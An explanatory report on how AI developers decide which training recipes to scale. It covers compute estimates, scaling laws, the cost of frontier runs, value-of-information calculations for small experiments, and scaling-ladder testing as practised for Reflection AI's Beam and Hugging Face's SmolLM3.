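# Deciding what to scale when large training runs are scarce

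## Large training runs, small experiments and the choice between them

Companies that build large AI models can do only a few very large training runs. Each run requires far more decisions about data, model design and settings than anyone could test at full size. Engineers therefore settle most of them with small experiments and trust the results to hold at a scale thousands of times larger. The *full run* is the large run that produces the model a developer intends to release. A *recipe* is the whole set of choices that define a run, and the *scaling decision* is whether to commit a large amount of compute to a given recipe.

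### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers that start out random. At each step of training, the software runs a batch of text through the model, measures how bad the predictions were, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions.

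The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 2 bits per token, and raising that probability to one half would reduce the loss to 1 bit.

Engineers choose the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how much each step changes the model's parameters) and the number of tokens in a batch. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists them for Beam, the company's first open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). Beam's learning rate rose for 3,547 steps to a peak of about 0.00076, then fell to a thousandth of that by the end of training. Those first steps covered 178.5 billion tokens, or about 50 million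 tokens a step.

A run also has a random seed, a number that determines its random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds end at slightly different losses, so a small gap between two recipes may be due to chance.

All of this describes pretraining, the first stage. In the second main stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful and harmless assistant among the things that RL teaches. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on the RL stage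 at all. An experiment that measures only pretraining loss therefore gives no direct evidence about RL, which can be a large part of training. Reflection pretrained Beam in under four weeks on 6,144 chips and then ran RL for four weeks on about 10,500 chips of the same type, so RL took at least 1.7 times as many chip-hours.

Beam is a mixture-of-experts model. Of its 52 layers, 49 each contain 256 separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks 8 of them for each token. As a result, each token passes through only 23.4 billion of the model's 501.3 billion parameters. These active parameters largely determine what the model costs to train and run.

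### Counting the compute

The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For pretraining, engineers use a simple estimate:

compute in FLOPs ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (active ones, for a mixture-of-experts model) and D is the number of tokens that the model processes. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOPs per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. The estimate omits some computation, mainly that of relating tokens to one another across long texts, and it does not cover RL.

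Beam processed 23.8 trillion tokens in pretraining, including repeats, from a corpus of 13.7 trillion unique tokens. Its pretraining compute was therefore about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs (6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion).

A test model with 300 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, needs 6 billion tokens. The same formula gives about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOPs for this run. The full run uses roughly 300,000 times as much compute.

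*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, converts FLOPs to dollars. It assumes a chip with a peak of about 10^15 FLOPs per second that achieves 15 to 35% of that peak in pretraining and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, one chip would finish the test run in 9 to 20 hours, at a cost of $13 to $60, and Beam's pretraining would cost $4 million to $19 million. These figures are rough because Reflection used newer and faster chips, but the ratio between the two costs does not depend on the rental price.

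The ratio of the full run's compute to the test's depends on how long the test model trains. Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, and Reflection held that number constant across model sizes in its own tests. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, a 300-million-parameter model would need about 300 billion tokens. The test would then take about 50 times as much compute, and the full run would be only some 6,000 times larger than the test.

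### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss or performance from model size, data and compute. Kaplan and colleagues published an influential set in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues another in 2022. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss and N and D are again parameters and tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^b the extra loss from finite data. Researchers train a number of small models of different sizes on different amounts of data, and find the five constants E, A, B, a and b that fit the results best.

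The exponents a and b are well below 1, so returns diminish steeply. If a were 0.3, halving the model-size term would take about ten times as many parameters.

The formula also gives the best way to split a fixed amount of compute between model size and training tokens. Compute is about 6ND, so a larger model must train on fewer tokens, and the loss is lowest where a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. If a developer always splits its compute this way, the loss above E falls as a power of compute alone, with exponent ab/(a + b). *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025), which studies how to forecast models' performance at generating answers, proves a similar link between a two-variable law and a compute-only law.

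A scaling law describes only the training recipe it was fitted to. Changing the training data or the architecture changes the constants, and the curves of two recipes can cross. For example, a recipe with a smaller A and a smaller a than another, but otherwise the same constants, can have the lower loss in small models and the higher loss in large ones. Fitting a separate law to every candidate would in principle reveal this, but it takes several runs per candidate, and small errors in the fit grow as it is extrapolated further. An error of 0.02 in the exponent a shifts the model-size term by about 9% between 300 million and 23.4 billion parameters, which could easily exceed the difference between the two recipes.

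### Why full runs are scarce

Frontier runs are expensive. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low estimates together gives a cost of about $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives about $1.2 billion. The true cost is probably well inside that range.

Large training runs also occupy chips for months. A cluster used for nothing else could complete two to four runs of that length in a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total computing capacity at the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. The GPT-4.5 run, which probably lasted from May to September 2024, must have used a large part of that capacity.

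Capacity has grown a lot since. OpenAI ended 2025 with the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that 1 million is enough for dozens of simultaneous runs on the scale of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Yet most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOPs each, including RL, according to company statements relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Under Denain and Wu's assumptions for pretraining, 10^26 FLOPs would cost roughly $120 million to $560 million. RL uses chips less efficiently, so the real cost may be higher, but it would still be a modest share of one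 quarter's spending.

The richest developers, then, could pay for several such runs, but not for one per idea. Ten yes-or-no changes to a recipe make 1,024 possible recipes. Even testing each change separately at full size would take eleven runs, including one with the unchanged recipe for comparison, while competitors went on releasing models. Developers can run out of time before they run out of money. OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI attributes this partly to market pressure, since a larger run would have taken longer.

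AI developers have to divide their compute between research and development (R&D) and inference, which means running finished models for customers. OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between the two in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and an estimated share of under a third on serving customers. The pressure to serve customers may well grow, since Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Smaller developers have far less to spend on either use. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

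Full training runs account for a surprisingly small share of R&D compute. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, both of which disclosed their spending on R&D compute in their listing documents.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs of released models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
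| Z.ai | second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These estimates have wide error bars. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video model Hailuo, whose training cost is especially uncertain. OpenAI's $5 billion is based on press reports of investor documents that included projections, and on Epoch AI's guess that $1 billion of reported research expense represented $2 billion of actual spending that year. If actual spending was only $1 billion, the share for final runs would be 12%, which would barely change the conclusion.

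The remaining 77 to 90% paid for more than small experiments. It also covered synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released, and some of the experiments were large. These figures are shares of spending, not of FLOPs. Chips stand idle more often during research, between jobs or while someone hunts for a bug, so final runs probably accounted for a higher share of FLOPs than of dollars. Still, all three companies spent several times more on working out what to train and on other R&D than on training the models they released. Denain and Wu suggest that companies at the frontier should need the most exploration, because the others can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

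### Three forms of the scaling decision

Most often the decision concerns what to include in a full run. For Beam, this included choosing a pretraining mix of about 35% English web text, 35% code and 24% science and technical material. Intuition is a poor guide to such choices. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports that scientific papers from the preprint server arXiv do not yield stronger models and can make small ones worse, although they look like ideal training text. The playbook is the company's account of training SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and its rule for changes to a recipe is "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps." A team cannot follow that rule completely, because two changes that each help alone may not help together, and no budget covers testing every combination. The harm from arXiv papers is also greater in smaller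 models, so a test at one size would not settle the question for another.

A developer must also decide whether to start training. Some should not train a model at all. Hugging Face blames many failed projects on a decision to train a model that nobody needed, and recommends first spending a few days trying to get the same result from an existing one. A company that is certain to train a model must still decide when to start. Another month of experiments may improve the recipe, but it delays the release, and chips reserved for the full run may sit idle or go to less valuable work. How long to keep testing depends on how serious a mistake would be and how likely another test is to change the plan.

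During a training run, the developer can see the loss and any faults that small experiments missed, and must keep deciding whether to continue. The compute already used can't be recovered, so the decision should depend on whether the remaining budget would be better used to continue the run, train a repaired version or start a different one. Hugging Face restarted the training of SmolLM3 after 1 trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens. By the 6ND estimate, the run had used about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOPs, enough for about 1,700 of the 300-million-parameter test runs.

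## What a wrong commitment costs and what a test is worth

Decision theory compares options by what each could gain or lose and how likely each outcome is. It also values evidence, since a test is worth running only if it improves the decision enough to justify the resources it uses.

Suppose a developer has a reliable baseline recipe and one untested change, such as a new optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training). One unit is 1% of the cost of the full run, and keeping the baseline scores 0. If the change works at full scale, the developer gains 20 units, because the baseline would have needed 20% more compute to match the result (a compute multiplier of 1.2). If the change fails, the developer loses 50 units through wasted compute and a late or weaker model. The developer puts the chance of success at 0.6. These numbers are hypothetical, and varying them shows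 when a test is worth running.

### Expected value and the break-even probability

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For adopting the change untested, it is

0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 50 = −8

The developer should therefore keep the baseline, even though the change will probably work. In general, a change that gains G with probability p and otherwise loses C is worth adopting only if p is above the break-even probability:

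p* = C / (G + C)

With a possible loss of 50 units and a possible gain of 20, a change is worth adopting only if its chance of success is above 50/70, or about 0.714. This threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If the possible loss were also 20 units, any change with a better than even chance of success would be worth adopting.

### The most that any test could be worth

Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000), worked out how to value evidence before collecting it. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* treated that value as a price, asking how much a construction company should pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid before making its own. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, give the formulas in terms of losses. In terms of gains, the expected value of perfect information is

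EVPI = E[max value] − max E[value]

The first term is the average result for a developer that always learns the truth before choosing. The second is the result of the best choice without that knowledge. In the example, a perfect test would let the developer adopt the change in the 60% of cases where it works and keep the baseline otherwise. That averages 0.6 × 20 = 12 units, against 0 for always keeping the baseline. The EVPI is therefore 12 units, which is the most any test of this change can be worth.

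The lecture slides *The value of information* calculate the same quantity as the expected loss of the best available action compared with perfect foresight. Keeping the baseline misses a gain of 20 in 60% of cases, so the expected loss is again 12. If the chance of success were above 0.714, the developer would adopt the change by default, and the EVPI would be the expected loss from its failures.

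### What an imperfect test is worth

Suppose that a medium-sized training run passes 90% of the changes that would work at full scale and 20% of those that would not. For 100 changes like this one, the average results would be:

| Test result | Would work at full scale | Would fail at full scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | 54 | 8 |
| Fail | 6 | 32 |

After a pass, the chance that the change works rises to 54/62, or 87%, and adopting it has an expected value of about 11 units. After a fail, the chance drops to 16% and the expected value to about −39. The developer should therefore adopt the change if it passes and keep the baseline if it fails. The expected value of sample information is

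EVSI = E over results [max E[value | result]] − max E[value]

A pass occurs 62% of the time. In 54% of all cases the test is passed and the developer gains 20 units, and in 8% it is passed and the developer loses 50. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is therefore 0.54 × 20 − 0.08 × 50 = 6.8 units, and the developer should spend no more than that on the test.

The test falls 5.2 units per change tested short of a perfect one because it makes two kinds of error. A false go commits compute to a recipe that turns out worse than the alternative. The 8 false gos in the table lost 400 units, or 4 per change tested. A false stop rejects a change that would have succeeded, and the 6 false stops lost 120 units, or 1.2 per change tested.

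### When testing is a waste

A test has no value if every possible result would lead to the same choice. In the table below, the test and the stakes stay fixed, and only the developer's initial estimate varies.

| Chance that the change works | Expected value if adopted untested | Worth of a perfect test | Worth of the medium-sized test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | −29 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −15 | 10 | 4 |
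| 0.60 | −8 | 12 | 6.8 |
| 0.714 | 0 | 14.3 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 0.90 | 13 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0.96 | 17.2 | 2 | 0 |

The test is most valuable at the break-even probability, where adopting the change and rejecting it look equally good. The result can't change the decision when the probability is below 0.36, because even a pass would not justify adopting the change, or above 0.95, because even a fail would not justify rejecting it.

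A test can also be better than chance and still be worthless. A test that passes 60% of good changes and 40% of bad ones is right 60% of the time, but a pass would raise the chance of success only from 0.60 to 0.69. That is still below break-even, so the developer would keep the baseline whatever the result.

Jackson and colleagues define the expected net benefit of sampling as the EVSI minus the cost of the test. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) gives a simple way to estimate that cost. Halving both the model and its training data cuts compute to about a quarter, so five runs at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of full scale together use about 55% of the compute of a full run. In the example, that would be 55 units, more than four times the value of even perfect information.

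A single run at 20% scale uses only 4 units. If it were as accurate as the medium-sized test, its net benefit would be 2.8. But if the developer must also train the baseline at that size, the test uses 8 units and is no longer worthwhile. If two candidate changes shared one baseline run, each test would use 6 units and be barely worthwhile.

Some evidence takes very little compute to get. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning (RL), recommends searching the logs and saved models of old runs before launching new ones. Its two programmes of this kind produced 22 findings with a small fraction of the compute that new experiments would have needed. It also advises cancelling an expensive RL run before launch if a quick evaluation shows that the starting model scores near 0% or near 100% on the tasks.

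Choosing test runs well also saves money. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, note that fitting the scaling laws used to plan multi-million-dollar runs can itself cost millions. Their method chooses experiments one at a time, based on how much each is expected to improve the forecast at large scale relative to its cost. Its forecasts were often almost as accurate as those from running every available experiment, and it used about 10% of the compute.

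Very small models take even less compute. A 300-million-parameter test like the one in the previous section would use about 0.0003 units compared with a run of Beam's size, so whether to run it depends mainly on whether its result should change anyone's mind. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues that scaling laws for pretraining extend to tiny models if tuning is rigorous, but warns that numerical extrapolation can compound small errors.

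Some developers skip most of the tests. In the podcast interview *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, Yi Tay of the startup Reka says his company could not afford the usual practice of testing ideas on successively larger models and keeping the winners. Its pretraining team of three to five people relied instead on many "Yolo runs" (from "you only live once"), which Tay says fortunately turned out well. Skipping tests can be justified if the researchers are very good at predicting what works, or if a useful test would take too much of the budget. Reka's success is weak evidence that either was true, because teams whose gambles failed are less likely to give interviews.

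In the example, a test of a single change can be worth at most 14.3% of a full run. OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai have R&D budgets that far exceed the cost of their final runs. Such budgets still make sense if a company has many ideas to test and can also use the results in later models.

### Is a false go always worse than a false stop?

A false go is usually easy to see, because the company has spent the compute and has a disappointing model months later than planned. Other recipes had to wait while the run occupied the chips, and customers may have moved to a competitor. Engineers can retry a rejected change in the next model, but they can't recover the months lost to a false go. If the company can afford only one large run, a false go may also leave it without money for a second attempt.

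A false stop leaves much less evidence than a false go. In the example, the developer would eventually discover all 8 false goes per hundred changes, but might never learn of the 6 false stops. The same problem affects runs already under way. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) opposes ending runs automatically based on a forecast, partly because a terminated run cannot recover or show that the forecast was wrong. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a study of whether language models can forecast training runs, proposes scoring future agents on the promising runs they stop by mistake as well as on the compute they save.

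This difference in visibility encourages excessive caution. Suppose that managers, embarrassed by failed runs, switch to a stricter test that passes only 2% of bad changes but also only 50% of good ones. False goes fall from 8 per hundred changes to fewer than 1, but false stops rise from 6 to 30. The test's value drops from 6.8 units to 5.6, so the company is worse off even though far fewer of its large runs fail. Occasionally training a rejected change at a larger size would expose the problem, but it would use some of the compute available for large runs.

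Gains can also last longer than losses. If the change works, the developer can use it in the next two full runs as well, for a total gain of 60 units. If it fails, the developer drops it and loses 50 units once. Adopting it untested then has an expected value of 16 units, and the break-even probability of success falls to 0.45. Gains from successful changes may also multiply. Ten independent changes that each have a compute multiplier of 1.2 would give a combined multiplier of 6.2, while a developer that rejected half of them would get only 2.5. In practice the gains often overlap, so the real difference would probably be smaller.

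Competition makes caution riskier. Epoch AI estimates that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. A company with such a short lead can lose much of it by testing for a few extra months.

These are good arguments against rejecting every uncertain change, but much weaker arguments against testing. When the gain lasts for three runs, the medium-sized test is worth 12.4 units, nearly twice as much as before, because a better decision then affects more compute. False goes are worse when a single failure would be very damaging and the company could soon retry a rejected idea, but false stops can easily do more harm when failures are easy to reverse and successes carry over from model to model.

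### Waiting for better chips or a better recipe

A developer may also postpone the full run. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, modelled this choice for a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed deadline T. If it buys chips and starts training at time S, the compute it gets per dollar is

H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

H₀ is the computing speed that a dollar buys at time zero, and g is its yearly growth rate. Starting later buys better chips but leaves less time to use them. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives the best length for the run:

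T − S = 1/g

With price-performance growing at a rate of 0.281 a year, the best length for a training run is about 3.6 years. Better algorithms are another reason to wait before starting, and including them shortens the best length to 1.2 years. Including growing budgets as well shortens it to 6.5 months, or 10.2 months if the developer can add new chips during the run.

Epoch AI has since updated its estimates. Algorithms improve about threefold a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.35, which gives a maximum sensible training run of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Frontier training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. If that trend continues, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

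At those rates, a dollar buys about 12% more effective compute with each month of waiting. A developer with twelve months until its deadline would lose a twelfth of its training time by starting a month later, but would still end up with about 3% more effective compute. With four months left, it would lose a quarter of its time and end up with about 16% less. For runs as short as those of GPT-4.5 and Beam, a developer with a fixed release date would be worse off waiting for general progress.

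The model is more useful for setting an upper limit than for choosing a start date. It assumes smooth progress, but new chips arrive in generations, so a short delay may bring no better hardware. It also assumes that the developer buys its chips for the run. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer renting a small part of the available capacity would do better to wait and then train briefly on many more chips. They expect uncertainty to favour shorter runs, since a long run ties up money while conditions change.

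According to *Sequential Decisions*, a set of Cambridge lecture slides, a basic theorem of expected utility is that postponing a decision is strictly better if the developer can meanwhile observe a free experiment that might change it. But delay is rarely free. If the full run costs $300 million, the 6.8-unit test is worth about $20 million. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or more than $4 billion a month. Leaving 1% of that capacity idle for a month would waste about $42 million, about twice what the test is worth. A developer that waits therefore needs other useful work for its chips. Alternatively, it could train the baseline now and test the change in time for the next model.

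The option to stop early can replace some testing. Suppose the developer could detect any failure soon enough to limit the loss to 15 units. Adopting the change untested would then have an expected value of +6, and the medium-sized test would be worth only 3.6. Stopping early helps only if failures show up early, and a recipe that trains normally but ends slightly worse than the baseline may have no early signs of failure.

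### Weak points in the calculation

The 0.6 chance of success is an estimate. A developer can look up how often similar changes worked in the past, but a truly new idea has few precedents. If the developer can only narrow the chance to between 0.4 and 0.8, the calculation cannot settle whether to adopt the change untested, because the break-even point lies inside that range. But for any estimate between 0.36 and 0.95, the developer should adopt the change if it passes the test and reject it if it fails. Testing therefore makes the decision much less dependent on the initial estimate, though the estimate still affects how much to spend on the test.

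Overconfidence in the test is more dangerous. *Evaluating the relative contribution of data sources in a Bayesian analysis* (2020) notes that the standard calculation assumes the same model of the evidence when planning a study and when analysing its results. Suppose the developer believes its test passes 20% of bad changes, but the true figure is 60% because many of them look good at medium size and fail at full scale. Following the test would then lose 1.2 units on average, which is worse than ignoring it and keeping the baseline. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) show that when probabilities are unknown, even information that is interpreted correctly can have negative value, depending on the decision-maker's attitude to that kind of uncertainty.

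The outcomes are also hard to price. Compute has a market price, but a three-month delay or the departure of frustrated researchers does not. A company may also give large losses more weight than their size alone would justify. Decision analysts often represent this with the utility function U(x) = 1 − e^(−x/ρ), where a smaller ρ means less tolerance for risk. With ρ at 50 units, the break-even probability in the example rises from 0.714 to 0.84. A small company that would not survive a failed run could reasonably reject a change that a richer one should adopt.

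Risk aversion also makes it harder to divide a testing budget. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* shows that two common measures of a test's value, the increase in expected utility and the highest price worth paying, can rank tests from different departments in opposite orders. The two measures are guaranteed to agree only if the organisation is indifferent to risk. Teams competing for test compute should therefore state what each test is worth in money or chip-hours, which managers can compare directly.

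Finally, a company's choices depend on how it combines the judgements of different people. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) studied how an organisation's structure affects the good projects it rejects and the bad ones it accepts. They compared hierarchies, where a project needs approval at successive levels, with polyarchies, where separate decision-makers can each approve one. Suppose two reviewers in the example make independent errors at the rates of the medium-sized test. Requiring both to approve yields 8.9 units on average, while requiring only one yields 4.7. If the stakes were reversed, with a gain of 50 and a loss of 20, requiring both would yield 24.0 and requiring only one would yield 26.8. Sah and Stiglitz considered the conditions that favour polyarchies more plausible across an economy. The large potential losses from full runs make them a better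 case for requiring both approvals, but two reviewers who rely on the same small experiment will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second approval will delay the decision without improving it much.

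## How changes are tested on models of increasing size

Developers usually test a change on a scaling ladder, a series of increasing model sizes. The change must pass at each size, called a rung, before moving to the next and finally entering the full run. Testing at several sizes shows whether the benefit grows, holds steady or shrinks as models get larger, which a test at one size can't show. Developers can use this trend to estimate the benefit at a size too expensive to test.

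### Beam's ladder

Reflection AI's ladder for Beam had models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and the target was 23.4 billion. All of the models on the ladder had the same ratio of width (the size of each layer) to depth (the number of layers). Larger models need a lower learning rate, so Reflection tuned the rate in many runs on the smaller models and fitted a formula to predict the best rate for the larger ones. Otherwise, a change might seem to help at some size only because the baseline's learning rate was badly chosen there. Reflection also limited the data for smaller models so that they repeated each source about as often as the full run would.

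The procedure for testing a change has five steps:

1. Train the baseline recipe on each rung and fit a curve that predicts its loss from compute.
2. Train the changed recipe on the same rungs.
3. Use the baseline curve to convert each new loss into a compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the baseline would need to match it.
4. Accept the change if it reliably saves compute across the rungs without making training less stable or lowering scores on other evaluations.
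5. From time to time, combine many proposed changes and train them together on the next-largest rung. If the result passes validation, the bundle becomes the new baseline.

Reflection applied this standard to every change in the pretraining recipe, including the data mixture and numerical precision. It treated any difference in compute below 5% as noise. It found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters, so the smallest test models were of little use for choosing between recipes.

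Bundling saves a lot of compute. When the number of tokens per parameter is fixed, compute grows with the square of model size, so a 6-billion-parameter run uses about 6.6% as much as Beam's full run. Suppose the ladder had rungs at 0.75, 1.5, 3 and 6 billion parameters. Testing ten changes separately on all four would take 87% of a full run's compute, while testing them separately on the smallest three and together on the largest would take about 28%. A bundle can also reveal changes that interfere with one another, but if it fails, the developer still has to find out which change caused the failure.

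### Converting a lower loss into saved compute

Reflection's baseline curve has the form

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is compute, a is positive, b is negative and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Solving for C gives the compute that the baseline needs to reach a loss L. Dividing that by the compute the changed recipe used gives the multiplier:

multiplier = (1/C) × ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

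There is a simpler form for comparing two runs that used the same compute. Let R be the baseline's reducible loss, meaning the part above c, and let d be the amount by which the change lowers it. Since R = aC^b, the formula becomes

multiplier = (1 − d/R)^(1/b)

With R = 1.0, b = −0.05 and d = 0.01, this is 0.99^(−20), or about 1.22. The baseline would need about 22% more compute to achieve an improvement in loss that looks tiny.

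The answer depends heavily on the exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published scaling laws and finds that nearly all exponents close to 0.05 come from fits that leave out c and treat the whole loss as reducible. For reducible loss alone, it gives an exponent of about 0.154. With b = −0.154, the same 0.01 improvement gives a multiplier of only 1.07. An exponent of −0.05 gives almost the same answer if R is the whole loss. For example, if c is 1.7, the whole loss is 2.7 and the multiplier is 1.08. Engineers therefore need to take b and c from the same fit, because combining an exponent from one kind of fit with a reducible loss from the other can make a change look about three times as valuable as it is.

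*ArchSpace* (2026) reports baseline ladders for the architectures of two open models, Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3, with up to 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size at each depth. With 10^18 FLOPs, the best losses were 3.474 for Qwen3.5 and 3.517 for OLMo 3. Tripling the compute lowered the OLMo 3 loss to 3.298. Interpolating between the two OLMo 3 results suggests that OLMo 3 would need about 1.24 times as much compute to match the Qwen3.5 loss at 10^18 FLOPs. These runs were very small, so the figure illustrates the method but is a poor guide to which architecture is better in a full run.

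### Reading the trend from rung to rung

In the hypothetical results below, each rung has twice as many parameters as the one before. The last row extends the trend by two more doublings, to about the size of Beam.

| Active parameters | Steady multiplier | Shrinking multiplier | Growing multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 billion | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.18 | 1.27 | 1.07 |
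| 3 billion | 1.21 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| 6 billion | 1.19 | 1.04 | 1.18 |
| 24 billion (projected) | 1.20 | 0.85 | 1.30 |

A developer that tested only the smallest model would choose the change with the shrinking multiplier, which is the only one of the three likely to make the full run worse. It would also dismiss the change with the growing multiplier as noise. If it tested the whole ladder, it would reject the change with the shrinking multiplier and adopt the other two. If each measured multiplier has an independent error of about 5%, a trend line through four of them has a projected error of about 8% at 24 billion parameters. That is small enough to reject the change with the shrinking multiplier, provided that the trend continues.

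The scaling laws of the two recipes determine which pattern appears. Suppose that the baseline's reducible loss is a₀C^b₀, the changed recipe's is a₁C^b₁, and both have the same c. Then

multiplier = (a₁/a₀)^(1/b₀) × C^(b₁/b₀ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the second factor is 1 and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If the changed recipe's loss falls more slowly with compute than the baseline's, the multiplier shrinks as compute grows and eventually drops below 1.

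If a change's multiplier stays constant as models grow, the gap in loss between the changed recipe and the baseline shrinks. With an exponent of −0.154, a multiplier of 1.2 means the changed recipe's reducible loss is always 2.8% lower than the baseline's, but the baseline's reducible loss itself falls as models grow. Someone comparing raw losses could mistake the shrinking gap for a fading benefit and reject a good change.

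Many useful changes seem to have steady multipliers. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) compared a new architecture, NESTOR, with a standard mixture-of-experts model and found multipliers between 1.13 and 1.29 at four scales, with no trend. The fitted exponents of the two architectures were equal to three digits. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) removed common improvements, such as newer optimizers and learning-rate schedules, from a small language model. Most were worth less than a factor of 2 each, and all of them together were worth less than a factor of 10. Their value hardly depended on scale within the range tested.

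Other changes become more valuable with scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates what developers gained by switching from the 2020 rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens to the 2022 rule. The estimated gain was a factor of about 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and about 4 for those the size of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. A developer that measured the gain only at GPT-2's size would still have been right to switch, but would have badly underestimated the benefit at PaLM's size.

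### Hugging Face's rules for changing a recipe

Hugging Face advises starting from an architecture and training set-up that have already produced a good model. Other developers will have found many of the faults in such a baseline, whereas a team that starts from scratch has to find them itself. Meta based Llama 3 on Llama 2, and Kimi K2's developers started from DeepSeek-V3's architecture.

Hugging Face has a rule against untested changes. It considers a change "derisked" when tests show that it either improves the capabilities the developer cares about or has another clear benefit, such as faster inference, lower memory use or more stable training, without reducing performance by more than the developer will accept. A team should therefore set that limit before running the test.

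Each ablation should change one thing and keep everything else the same, including the approximate number of parameters. A successful change becomes part of the baseline for the next test. If the budget allows, the team can also remove accepted changes from the finished recipe one at a time to check that each still helps alongside the others. Hugging Face warns against trying every value of every setting and would skip any test without a clear connection to the model's purpose or to better training.

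Loss alone is a poor criterion for some of these tests. A model trained on Wikipedia has a lower loss than one trained on web pages because Wikipedia's text is easier to predict, but it may be no more capable. Losses per token also can't be compared between models with different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Reflection avoided this problem by measuring loss per byte of text. Hugging Face added benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and common sense to its small tests.

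For most architecture tests, Hugging Face trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took eight H100 chips about a day and a half. It also ran tests on the full 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 with 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion. These larger tests use the final model's size, but they can't reveal effects that appear only late in training.

The tests took a large share of the project's compute:

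| Part of the SmolLM3 project | Chip-hours | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main pretraining run | 276,480 | 63% |
| Ablations for pretraining | 69,120 | 16% |
| Ablations for mid-training (a later stage with different data) | 46,080 | 11% |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 | 11% |

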